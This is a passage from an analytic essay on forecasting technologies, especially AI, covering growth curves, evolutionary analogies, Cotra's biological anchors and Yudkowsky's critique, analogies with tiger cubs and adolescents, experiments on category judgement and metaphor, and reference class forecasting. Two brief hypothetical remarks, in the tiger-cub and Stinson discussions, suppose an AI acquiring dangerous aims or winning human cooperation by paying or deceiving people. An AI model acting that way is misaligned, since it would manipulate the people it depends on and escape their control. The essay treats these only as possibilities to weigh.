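|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |
| 20 | 100 | 9,906 |

After three periods, the two sizes differ by about 7 percent, although one will end up a hundred times larger than the other. An observer whose measurements could be wrong by 10 percent could not tell them apart. The difference is easier to see in the fifth period, when the smaller one grows by 76 percent and the larger one still almost doubles. But by then the smaller one has reached a quarter of its final size.

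In principle, a forecaster with exact measurements could work out the ceiling from the first few points, since the smaller curve is already slowing very slightly. But she would have to be sure that the growth was logistic, and real technologies are not so regular. Sales can slow because of a recession, and engineers can get past an apparent limit by changing the design. Ansari and Garud, who write about mobile communications, describe the S-curve as the usual view of how technologies develop, but that view does not specify how high the curve will go.

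Embryologists predict the adult size of a mouse from its species rather than from the growth of the embryo. Technology forecasters similarly can't rely on early growth figures for the upper limit on a technology's adoption, and in practice they often infer it from the category they assign the technology to. Early sales of radio, for example, could have been the same whether its market was limited by the number of ships or the number of homes.

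The same arithmetic counts against confident dismissals. Exponential growth always stops, but pointing this out doesn't distinguish between the two curves in the example, because both stop. They differ in where they stop, and fast growth is nearly equal evidence for either stopping point.

### Evolutionary models

An embryo develops according to inherited instructions, whereas a population of animals can evolve into a new kind of animal. Evolution may be the better comparison for a technology, because what kind of thing the technology is remains partly undecided. Three evolutionary or life-cycle models have influenced innovation research, and each leads to different predictions.

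Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, bases his model on punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and new ones appear in comparatively short bursts. He argues that the decisive event in a technology's history is usually a kind of speciation, in which people apply an existing technology to a new use. The technology may hardly change at that moment, but its new users judge it by different standards and may have much more money to spend, so it develops in a new direction. The new form may later spread to other uses and replace older technologies.

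Levinthal tests the idea on wireless communication. According to the chronology that opens Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, Heinrich Hertz sent and detected wireless signals in his laboratory in 1887, Marconi received a message over two miles in 1896, and Lee de Forest applied for a patent in 1907 on the triode, a vacuum tube that could amplify a signal. Hertz wanted to study electromagnetic waves, so his apparatus only had to make them detectable across a room. Telegraph companies needed signals to travel much farther, and broadcasters later needed clear speech and music and a receiver that a family could afford. Engineers had a new problem to solve with each change of use, and their solutions soon made the equipment look like a different invention.

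A forecaster who accepts this model should expect surprises to come more from new users than from laboratory breakthroughs. She should look for groups who could use a technology roughly as it is, and ask what they would want from it and how much they could pay. She should also distrust any forecast that extends a single measure of performance, because the next group of users may care about something else. The model doesn't predict which new use will succeed. The analogy with biology is also imperfect, because animal species rarely exchange genes once they have separated, while engineers can take a part from any technology and put it in another.

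Exaptation is a related idea that applies to single features. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, criticized biologists for using "adaptation" both for features that natural selection had built for their present role and for features that are useful now, however they arose. They proposed "exaptation" for features that organisms have co-opted. The language blog hellog (2015), using a table from their paper, lists two kinds: features that evolved for one use and then acquired another, and features that did not arise directly through natural selection. Feathers are an example of the first kind. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers grew on dinosaurs that could not fly, so they must have evolved for something else.

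Radio is a good parallel to the second sort of exaptation. Anyone with a receiver could listen to a wireless message, which was an unintended defect for Marconi's customers, who wanted privacy, but was what attracted broadcasters. A forecaster looking for exaptations would therefore list a technology's side effects and faults as well as its intended functions, and ask who might want them. She would have a usefully longer list of candidate categories, but she still wouldn't know which are likely or when they will arrive. One reason to expect exaptation to happen faster in technology than in nature is that inventors, unlike natural selection, can search for new uses on purpose.

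William Abernathy and James Utterback described the product life cycle in *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978). In their model, a new industry starts with many competing designs because neither makers nor buyers know what the product should be. Eventually one dominant design wins most of the market, and firms stop experimenting with the product and compete by making it more cheaply. Early motorists, for example, could buy cars that ran on steam, electricity or petrol. After Ford's Model T succeeded, the company concentrated on production, and the car's price fell from 850 dollars in 1908 to under 300 in the mid-1920s.

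In a 2015 model by Grodal and colleagues, summarised in Coccia's *A New Classification of Technologies* (2017), both a technology's designs and the categories people use for them diverge at first and then converge. Makers combine older designs into new ones, their earlier choices limit what they can combine next, and producers and users gradually abandon some designs and invest in the rest. The pattern in categories suggests that disagreement over what a technology is may be normal in its early years and may end when the designs settle.

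Products in the life-cycle model start out different and become more alike, which is nearly the reverse of von Baer's rule that embryos start alike and diverge. A forecaster using von Baer's rule would expect today's AI systems to diverge widely, while one using the life-cycle model would expect most of them to disappear and the rest to resemble each other. Both patterns can happen at different levels, as when car makers converged on the petrol engine while towns and industries found increasingly varied uses for cars.

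The life-cycle model is the easiest of the three to test, because an analyst can count the competing designs and see whether firms are spending more on improving the product or on cutting production costs. However, she may recognise a dominant design only in hindsight. The model works best for a product that buyers can compare with its rivals. It is less useful for a technology that might help to design its own replacement, because it assumes that only engineers improve the design.

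Coccia prefers a comparison with ecology. He classifies technologies by their relations with the technologies they depend on, using terms such as parasitism, where one gains at the other's expense, and mutualism, where both benefit. In his view, a technology's future depends heavily on its partners, as the laser's use in telephone networks depended on optical fibre. He acknowledges that biological and technological processes differ vastly, and his proposed scheme still needs testing against cases.

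### Biological anchors

The analogies so far suggest what to look for, but not when to expect it. In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used biology to forecast when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would become affordable. She assumed the main obstacle was the amount of computation needed to train it. Nobody knew that amount, so she estimated it from several biological processes that had produced intelligence, and called these estimates anchors.

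Her anchors differ in whether they treat training an AI system as most like a child growing up, evolution, or something in between. The figures below are approximate numbers of arithmetic operations.

| Anchor | What it counts | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | A human brain's activity from birth to about the age of 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ or more | 20% |
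| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | About a thousand times more | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | About a million times more | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first ones evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
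| None of these | | | 10% |

Cotra calculated the lifetime figure by multiplying the brain's estimated speed, roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, by the number of seconds a 32-year-old has lived, about a billion (10⁹). This gives 10²⁴ operations, which she then adjusted because a machine would likely learn less efficiently than a child. The horizon matters in the neural-network anchors because a system needs more computation for each training example when feedback on its performance takes longer to arrive.

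For each anchor, Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computation, accounting for cheaper hardware, higher spending on training, and better algorithms that reduce the amount needed. She then combined the anchors in a weighted mixture, which gave about a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Those dates depend heavily on the weights. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years and nothing else changed, closing that gap would take about 140 years. A forecaster certain of the lifetime anchor would have expected transformative AI almost immediately, while one certain of the evolution anchor might not have expected it this century. Cotra based the estimate for each anchor on biology, but she had to choose the weights using her own judgement.

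Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on catastrophic risk from AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one uses doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict the arrival of human-level AI by asking when computers will use 20 watts. He also cited a failed forecast from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that machines would match human intelligence by about 2010. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate before then, but they were nowhere near human intelligence.

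Yudkowsky thought researchers would probably reach advanced AI through methods nobody had yet invented, which would need a different amount of computation from any of the anchors. In a mixture forecast, that would mean giving the catch-all most of the weight. Even if he and Cotra had agreed on its weight, they would have disagreed about how it affected the date. Cotra's 10 percent for "none of these" represented the possibility that transformative AI would need more computation than her anchors allowed, so it added nothing to the chance of an early arrival. Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring transformative AI sooner than her median.

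Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting bounds than for choosing a year. If a very wasteful training method would become affordable this century, a more efficient one could only bring the date forward. This argument is a good defence of the modest claim that transformative AI is more likely than not before 2100, but it depends on the wasteful method working. It also gives little support to a median of 2052, the figure people tended to quote.

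Later evidence has cast doubt on some of Cotra's inputs. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by a team led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Over ten years, a halving time of two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16, and one of eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. Progress on language models may not carry over to every skill a transformative system would need, but a difference that large would make the forecast date many years earlier. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median forward to 2040.

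GPT-4 also provides a partial test of the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, roughly twenty times the unadjusted estimate for a human brain through childhood and early adulthood. GPT-4 did not transform the economy as the industrial revolution did. This counts against the lowest version of the anchor, but much less against the higher versions that allow for inefficient learning.

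Yudkowsky was right that the anchors could not fix a date, and events have so far moved in the direction he expected, but they have not confirmed his reason for expecting it. Much of the progress since 2020 came from training larger neural networks on more data, which is close to what Cotra's most heavily weighted anchors describe. Her choice of category seems to have held up better than her estimate of the pace of progress within it.

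### Tiger cubs, children and adolescents

Other analogies compare AI systems to things that already have aims of their own. Their value as forecasts depends on whether AI systems will also have aims and pursue them, which the comparison cannot establish.

In an April 2025 interview with CBS, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compared people who build AI to the owner of a very cute tiger cub. Hinton said the owner should worry unless he can be sure that the cub won't want to kill him when it grows up. His point about strength is sound, since it is unwise to rely on controlling something that will later be able to overpower its owner.

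The rest of the comparison's force comes from what people know about tigers. Thompson's observer cannot identify the embryo, but everyone who looks at Hinton's cub knows it will become a predator, because earlier cubs did. The cub inherited its hunting instincts from ancestors that lived by killing, and an AI system has no such ancestors. It might acquire dangerous aims from its training, and there may be good arguments and experiments to suggest that it will, but the conclusion has to rest on those rather than on the analogy. Comparing AI to a puppy instead would suggest a more cheerful conclusion with equally little evidence.

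The comparison with a child is usually more hopeful. Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager* discusses Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", in which people raise digital creatures called digients over many years. Ana, one of the carers, decides that it takes twenty years to teach the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world. Stinson adds that today's systems are trained with questions and corrections, much as old-fashioned schoolmasters drilled their pupils, whereas children learn by handling objects and living with other people. She suggests that if people raised an AI well, they might trust it to make its own decisions in its adolescence, and might even owe it that freedom.

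Ana's view conflicts with the lifetime anchor, although both start from a child. Cotra counted the operations in a child's brain, which a fast enough computer could perform in weeks. Ana thinks a child's years of experience cannot be compressed, in which case faster chips would not shorten the process much. When GPT-4 was new, Stinson doubted that larger models and more data would be enough to produce general intelligence. Her claim is about what machines can learn from text, so researchers can test it directly without deciding whether a machine is like a child.

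The comparison is weakest on values. Parents have great influence over a child because they work with dispositions it inherits along with a human brain, such as a need for affection and a tendency to copy the people around it. Stinson's proposal depends on an AI system either having similar dispositions or acquiring them through experience. The digients do so in Chiang's story, but that is no evidence that real systems would. Stinson's argument about dependence is stronger. The digients suffer when the platform they run on becomes obsolete, and Stinson argues that any real AI would likewise need electricity, servers and human labour, and so would have to secure people's cooperation. But a system might get that cooperation by paying or deceiving people, without sharing their values.

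In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares humanity, rather than AI, to an adolescent. He took the phrase "technological adolescence" from the film version of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived that stage without destroying itself. In Amodei's comparison, humanity is about to gain great power before it has shown that it can use it responsibly. He therefore doesn't need to assume that an AI system will grow up like a person, though he argues separately that such systems may behave in dangerous ways.

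He does borrow the idea that the danger is a temporary stage. People know that nearly all teenagers become adults because billions already have. Nobody has watched another civilisation go through a period like this one, so there is no record to show how often civilisations survive it, how long it lasts, or whether anything like adulthood follows. In the film, too, the astronomer could only ask a civilisation that had survived.

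## Experiments on how people predict when a category is unclear

A forecaster who uses the mixture formula considers every category a technology might belong to. Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way without being told to, and how easily a label, a historical reminder or a metaphor can push them towards one category. Most of the participants were students or paid online volunteers who spent a few minutes on something that did not matter to them, so these experiments are better evidence of habits of thought than of the accuracy of professional forecasts.

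### Averaging over categories or choosing one

The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1991 that people do roughly what the mixture formula requires, as Chen, Ross and Murphy (2013) explain.

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross tested this idea in *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations* (1994). They showed university students groups of coloured shapes and said that a different child had drawn each group. Then they described a new drawing, such as a triangle, and asked which child had probably drawn it and how likely it was to have another feature, such as a certain colour. The students could not be sure which child had drawn it, because more than one had drawn triangles.

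Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60 percent chance that Anna drew the triangle and a 40 percent chance that Ben did, and that 80 percent of Anna's drawings are red. If half of Ben's are red, a student who averages across both children should put the chance of red at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68 percent. If none of Ben's are red, the answer falls to 48 percent. A student who thinks only about Anna will say 80 percent both times. The experimenters could therefore vary the less likely child's drawings and see whether the predictions changed.

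*Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012) reports that the students' predictions generally did not change. The students knew they might have picked the wrong child, but they predicted as if they had picked the right one. The main weakness of this evidence is that it rests on finding no difference, and an experiment can also miss a real difference because it is too small or measures too roughly. A student could also have ignored the children and counted how many of the triangles were red.

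In the first experiment of Ross and Murphy's *Category-based predictions* (1996), people still relied on one category even after the experimenters emphasised that it might be wrong. In three further experiments, people sometimes used several categories when they associated the feature in question with the less likely one, but this did not lead them to use several categories in later predictions. If technology forecasters behave the same way, they may consider that AI could be a weapon when asked about attacks on power grids, but not when the next question is about economic growth.

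In *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, Murphy and Ross later developed a method that could show whether a person had used one category or several for each answer. They used it to show that people did combine categories under some conditions. In a 2012 paper, Murphy and colleagues reported five experiments with simple artificial categories. Most participants focused on the most likely category, but a minority consistently combined information from all of them, so Anderson's model seems to describe that minority rather well and the majority badly.

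The minority's method may be fairly easy to teach. Murphy and colleagues cite Zhao and Osherson (2010), who found that people came close to the formula, at least in some contexts, when they had to estimate its components separately. People tend to skip this step, and a forecaster completes it by writing down a weight and a prediction for each category.

### The first label for a new product

In the experiments with drawings, the students could see all the categories and their members. But buyers of a new product often start with a single category that an advertiser has suggested. Moreau, Markman and Lehmann studied this in *What Is It?* (2001) with a digital camera, at a time when none of the 40 people in a preliminary test had ever seen one.

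In the first experiment, 128 American undergraduates saw two advertisements for the same camera, the DX-250, for 45 seconds each. One said that it worked like a camera and the other that it worked like a scanner. Half the students saw the camera version first. The students marked on the plan of an electronics shop where they would look for the product, some after the first advertisement and the rest after both. In a second experiment, with 83 students, the advertisements explained what each comparison covered: people could *take* pictures as they would with a camera and *process* them as they would with a scanner.

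| Share who looked in the camera department | Camera advertisement first | Scanner advertisement first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, after one advertisement | 74% | 32% |
| Experiment 1, after both | 59% | 35% |
| Experiment 2, after one advertisement | 66% | 25% |
| Experiment 2, after both | 57% | 31% |

The second row is the most important because those students all received the same information, but in different orders. The earlier advertisement had more influence, even though the more recent one should have been fresher in their minds. Students who chose different departments also expected different picture quality, which they indicated by picking one of three photographs, scored from 1 for the blurriest to 3 for the sharpest. Among those who had seen both advertisements, the average was 1.79 for students who chose the camera department and 1.41 for those who chose computers. Students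 who expected better pictures liked the product more.

Moreau and colleagues conclude that explaining each comparison partly removes the advantage of the first label, but the shop plan results give little support for this. Among students who had seen both advertisements, the order made a difference of 24 percentage points in the first experiment and 26 in the second. Only the first difference was statistically significant, probably because the second experiment had fewer students.

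The better evidence comes from the students who chose a department after seeing one advertisement and then saw the other advertisement. In the first experiment, their choice still predicted the picture quality they expected (a correlation of 0.34). In the second experiment, the correlation was almost zero, which suggests that they had used the new comparison to revise their expectations. But this result comes from only about forty students.

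Where people would look for a product is also an imperfect measure of what they think it is. A student might regard the DX-250 as a camera and still guess that shops kept it beside the computers. The experiment measured people's first impressions, but anyone who bought a DX-250 would soon have seen how good its pictures were. First impressions matter most for decisions that people have to make before they get such feedback.

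### Reminders of Munich and Vietnam

Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant resemblances influence people's decisions. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he described an invented crisis to 42 political science undergraduates, in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour, and asked what the United States should do.

The versions differed in details that should not have mattered. In one, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, details that recalled the Second World War and the failed attempt to appease Hitler at Munich. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the version that recalled the 1930s recommended a more forceful intervention.

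Each group had so few students that the experiment could detect only a large effect, and its estimate of the effect's size is unreliable. Gilovich's other two studies are more useful for judging whether experts are immune to the effect. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The participants judged players for a living, although they probably took less care over an imaginary player than over a recruit they would have to pay for.

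Politicians may settle on a policy first and then look for a precedent to defend it. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined the Munich and Vietnam analogies among members of Congress with this possibility in mind. If ideology and party determine how members vote, the analogy does not explain the vote, however often they repeat it in debate. Gilovich's experiment avoids this problem because he, not the students, chose the analogy. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons or to electricity have usually chosen the comparison themselves, so a survey finding that they favour matching policies would not show that the comparison persuaded them.

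### Crime as a beast or a virus

Metaphors also appear in debates about regulating technologies, but the best-known experiments on their influence concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. The students then proposed solutions in their own words. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent emphasised enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest of each group emphasised social reforms. Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor was the part of the report that influenced them most.

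A second experiment, conducted online, changed only the word "beast" or "virus" and produced a similar gap. The effect disappeared when people instead thought of a synonym for one of the words before reading a report without the metaphor. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. It affected what people wanted to investigate further when it came first, but not when it came in the last sentence. This fits the camera experiment, in which the earlier label had more influence.

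Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the main result. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. They followed a later version of the crime study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which people chose among five listed policies, and added a neutral report that called crime a "problem". None of the four experiments found any effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 participants each and could have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026, enough for a good chance of detecting one. In the two experiments that also asked for opinions before people read the report, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

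Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the meaning of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. Both teams had counted these programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated them at 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated them at 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, the data from Steen's fourth experiment showed a gap of about 5 percentage points in the predicted direction. Under the old scoring, the combined data from that experiment and a new one of their own had shown a gap in the opposite direction.

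Separate participants gave the new ratings, which counts in favour of the new scoring. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopted it after seeing that the old scoring failed, and an effect that reverses when one answer changes category is not very secure. Their last experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. In that experiment, 521 people chose between more police patrols and better education, and 61 percent of those who read about a beast chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of those who read about a virus.

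| Experiment | Answers compared | How people answered | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, first | 455 | Own words | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, second | 246 | Own words | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, fourth | 697 | First choice of five, original scoring | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, second | 521 | Choice of two | 61% | 53% |

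Steen's participants chose from a list, so their results don't show whether metaphors matter more when people have to think of solutions themselves. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, used an open-ended question with 115 German speakers, mostly students. They found the predicted effect, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed both approaches equally and testing for a difference in one direction only. With the original scoring, the result was not statistically significant.

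Metaphors probably have an effect under some conditions, but a much smaller one than the first experiments suggested. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that metaphors made more difference than political party. But in their 2015 two-choice experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 percentage points, almost three times the gap between the metaphors.

Findings about crime may also not carry over to new technologies. People already know what crime is, and Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may influence only those who need it to understand the subject. The students in the camera experiment did need the label, and it had a large effect on them. On this view, metaphors for AI should have mattered most to people who had not yet used it, and should matter less as it becomes familiar.

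In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how human-like the system seemed and how people divided credit and responsibility for the artwork. The experiment did not ask participants to forecast AI's development or choose a law for it, so it does not show whether the same wording would change a forecast. Someone might blame an "agent" more for a bad painting without expecting it to transform the economy. The experiment also predates the wide use of chatbots, which have given many people their own impressions of what AI is.

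### Structured analogies and training

If people tend to adopt the first comparison that comes to mind, one remedy is to make them search for others. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a procedure for this in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid, with the names disguised, and asked them to predict which of several listed decisions the parties had made.

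Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and noted which of the possible decisions matched its outcome. An administrator then derived the forecasts from these notes, so the experts could not adjust them to suit their first impressions. The unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while the forecasts derived from the notes were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one.

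The 60 percent figure is partly due to what those experts already knew, so it does not show that anyone could do as well by listing a second analogy. The method also suits pay disputes and takeovers better than AI, because no forecaster has direct experience of analogies for AI such as the introduction of the steam engine or the printing press. Forecasters using it would still have to write down where each comparison fits and where it fails, much as the explanatory advertisements did for the digital camera.

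*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested training on a larger scale, using four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the organisers randomly assigned some of them to a course that lasted less than an hour. The course taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and to start from those classes' base rates. In each year, the trained forecasters' errors were 6 to 11 percent smaller than the untrained group's. Errors were measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened.

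This is the strongest evidence that a remedy works on real forecasts, because forecasters were randomly assigned to training and the events were real. But the course also taught updating, averaging and several other skills, and Chang and colleagues left separating their effects to later research. Most of the questions resolved within months, and forecasters could often find a reasonable base rate. Training in comparison classes may help much less when forecasters disagree about which class a technology belongs to. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to correct the forecaster, either.

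### How far the results apply to real technologies

The tendency to predict from one category probably extends to experts. It appeared even when experimenters had made the categories simple and pointed out the uncertainty. With a real technology, the categories are more complicated and the uncertainty is easier to miss. An irrelevant comparison swayed Gilovich's coaches despite their expertise, and Green and Armstrong's unaided experts did little better than guessing. The sizes of the effects are harder to generalize. For example, the gap of 24 percentage points between students who saw two advertisements in different orders cannot be used to estimate how much an economist's view of AI depends on the first article she read about it.

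Over years of thought, an expert could become less attached to her first category as she hears rival descriptions and sees some of her predictions fail. She could also become more attached to it if it determines what evidence she looks for. In another of their 2011 experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 178 people which aspect of the city's crime problem they would investigate. Forty percent of those who had read crime described as a beast chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who had read it described as a virus. Each person made only one choice, so the experiment does not show that such differences build up over time. But an expert who classes AI with electricity may well spend years studying how firms adopt it, while one who expects AI to improve itself studies how well AI systems do research. Each would then accumulate evidence that the other hardly looks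 at.

None of the experiments on single categories reproduced the way experts work alongside other experts. A group can produce a mixture forecast even if none of its members does. Suppose ten forecasters in the earlier growth example each considered only one category. If six chose the consumer product, three the general-purpose technology and one the self-improving technology, their average forecast would still equal the mixture forecast of 3.2 points. If all ten chose the most likely category, as most people in the laboratory did, they would agree on 0.5 points, and their agreement would make that forecast seem much more certain than it was.

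## How past technology forecasts depended on the class chosen

Reference class forecasting is one way to check a forecast that experts agree on. It applies the outside view by comparing the forecast with records of similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in 1979, and transport planners later began using it regularly. It works best where people agree on which cases are similar.

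### From a school curriculum to railways

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides reference class forecasting into three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past cases that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new case. She then works out how the outcomes in that class were distributed. Finally, she places the new case in that distribution, moving it above or below the middle only if she has evidence that it differs from the average.

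Kahneman's favourite example is a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum for a new subject. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall similar teams at the same stage. He said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought their own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

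The expert knew about the other teams when he made his first estimate, but he hadn't thought to use them. Once he did, nobody seems to have questioned whether other curriculum teams were the right comparison.

Transport planners have much better data than one expert's memory. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) compared the budgets of 258 projects with their final costs. Nine out of ten projects went over budget, and estimates had not improved in seventy years. The British Department for Transport then commissioned Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to produce "uplifts", percentages that planners add to a budget so that it has a chosen chance of covering the final cost.

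| Type of project | Projects in the 2005 data | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

Even here, the choice of class affects the estimate. The British scheme treats guided buses on wheels as road projects and guided buses on tracks as rail projects. To have an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, a £100 million project would need £132 million if classed as road and £157 million if classed as rail. But planners have good records for both classes, so they know the choice makes a difference of £25 million.

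The consultants Ove Arup first applied the uplifts in October 2004, to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risks, making about £320 million. Arup used the rail uplift and got £400 million. Classing the tram with roads would have given £337 million, only slightly above the promoter's figure.

The same guidance gives a range of 10 to 200 percent for computer systems, but no distribution showing which figures are likely. A planner with a £100 million budget learns only that she might need between £110 million and £300 million. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the right class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. He argues that most projects are new only to the people planning them. Other cities' metros are an obvious class for a city building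 its first metro, for example, but there was no such class for the first broadcasting station.

### A direct test of different classes

A forecaster with enough past cases can approach the reference class problem by testing which choice of class works best. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) did this in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, using data on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. Financial analysts typically compare a firm with others in its industry, and the study tested whether another kind of similarity would give better forecasts of sales growth.

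One study forecast a firm's growth from a given year using earlier records of other firms whose later growth was already known by that year. It ranked these records by a single characteristic, such as profit margin, and kept the ones closest to the firm in question. A class size of 2.5 percent, for example, meant the nearest 1.25 percent above the firm and the nearest 1.25 percent below. The growth rates in this class became the forecast. The study tried 27 characteristics with different class sizes and lengths of history, for 324 combinations in all, and compared them with classes based on industry codes and on bands of firm size.

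If such forecasts are right, a tenth of firms should grow more slowly than the 10th percentile of their forecasts, half should grow more slowly than the median, and so on. Theising and colleagues checked nine percentiles. For the best version of each method, the table gives the average gap between the expected and actual percentages of firms, calculated from their results.

| Class chosen by | 1 year ahead | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
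|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past change in operating margin | 0.17 points | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Size band (sales) | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Broad industry | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Narrow industry | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 3.18 |

The best classes consisted of firms whose operating margin, or profit before interest and tax as a share of sales, had changed by a similar amount over the previous six to ten years. Grouping firms by industry, the obvious choice, gave worse forecasts than grouping them by size at every horizon. Narrow industry classes also did worse than broad ones, which fits Franklin's advice to narrow a class only by relevant features.

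These gaps measure whether the forecasts were right on average, not how informative they were. A forecaster who put every firm in one class could also score well if growth across the economy stayed steady, but she would make the same forecast for every firm. Forecasts based on the margin classes were a little more informative. In those made in 2018, the median growth for the next year was about zero for a firm near the bottom of the range of margin changes and 4.7 percent for one near the top.

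With so many combinations, some of the winner's lead is probably due to luck, although changes in margin took the top three places at all four horizons. The test also left out firms that disappeared before their growth could be measured, and only 48 percent of firms survived for ten years.

Forecasts for Amazon show what a reference class can add to expert opinion. In 2018, 43 analysts predicted that the company's sales would grow by 14 to 23 percent in a year. Only about a quarter of the firms in its class had grown by more than 14 percent. Theising and colleagues conclude that the analysts needed good reasons for their optimism. They may have had some, since the class was chosen without considering Amazon's own history of rapid growth.

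### Forecasting what a technology will cost

Nobody has records of 21,808 technologies, but researchers do have cost records for several dozen. They usually describe them with one of two laws. Theodore Wright studied aircraft production in 1936 and proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and others generalised this into a law that cost falls at a constant rate over time. If x is the total number of units ever made and t is time in years, the laws are:

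Wright: cost = a × x⁻ʷ

Moore: cost = c × e⁻ᵐᵗ

The constants a and c set the starting cost, and w and m determine how fast it falls. Under Wright's law, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ. The percentage fall per doubling is the *learning rate*.

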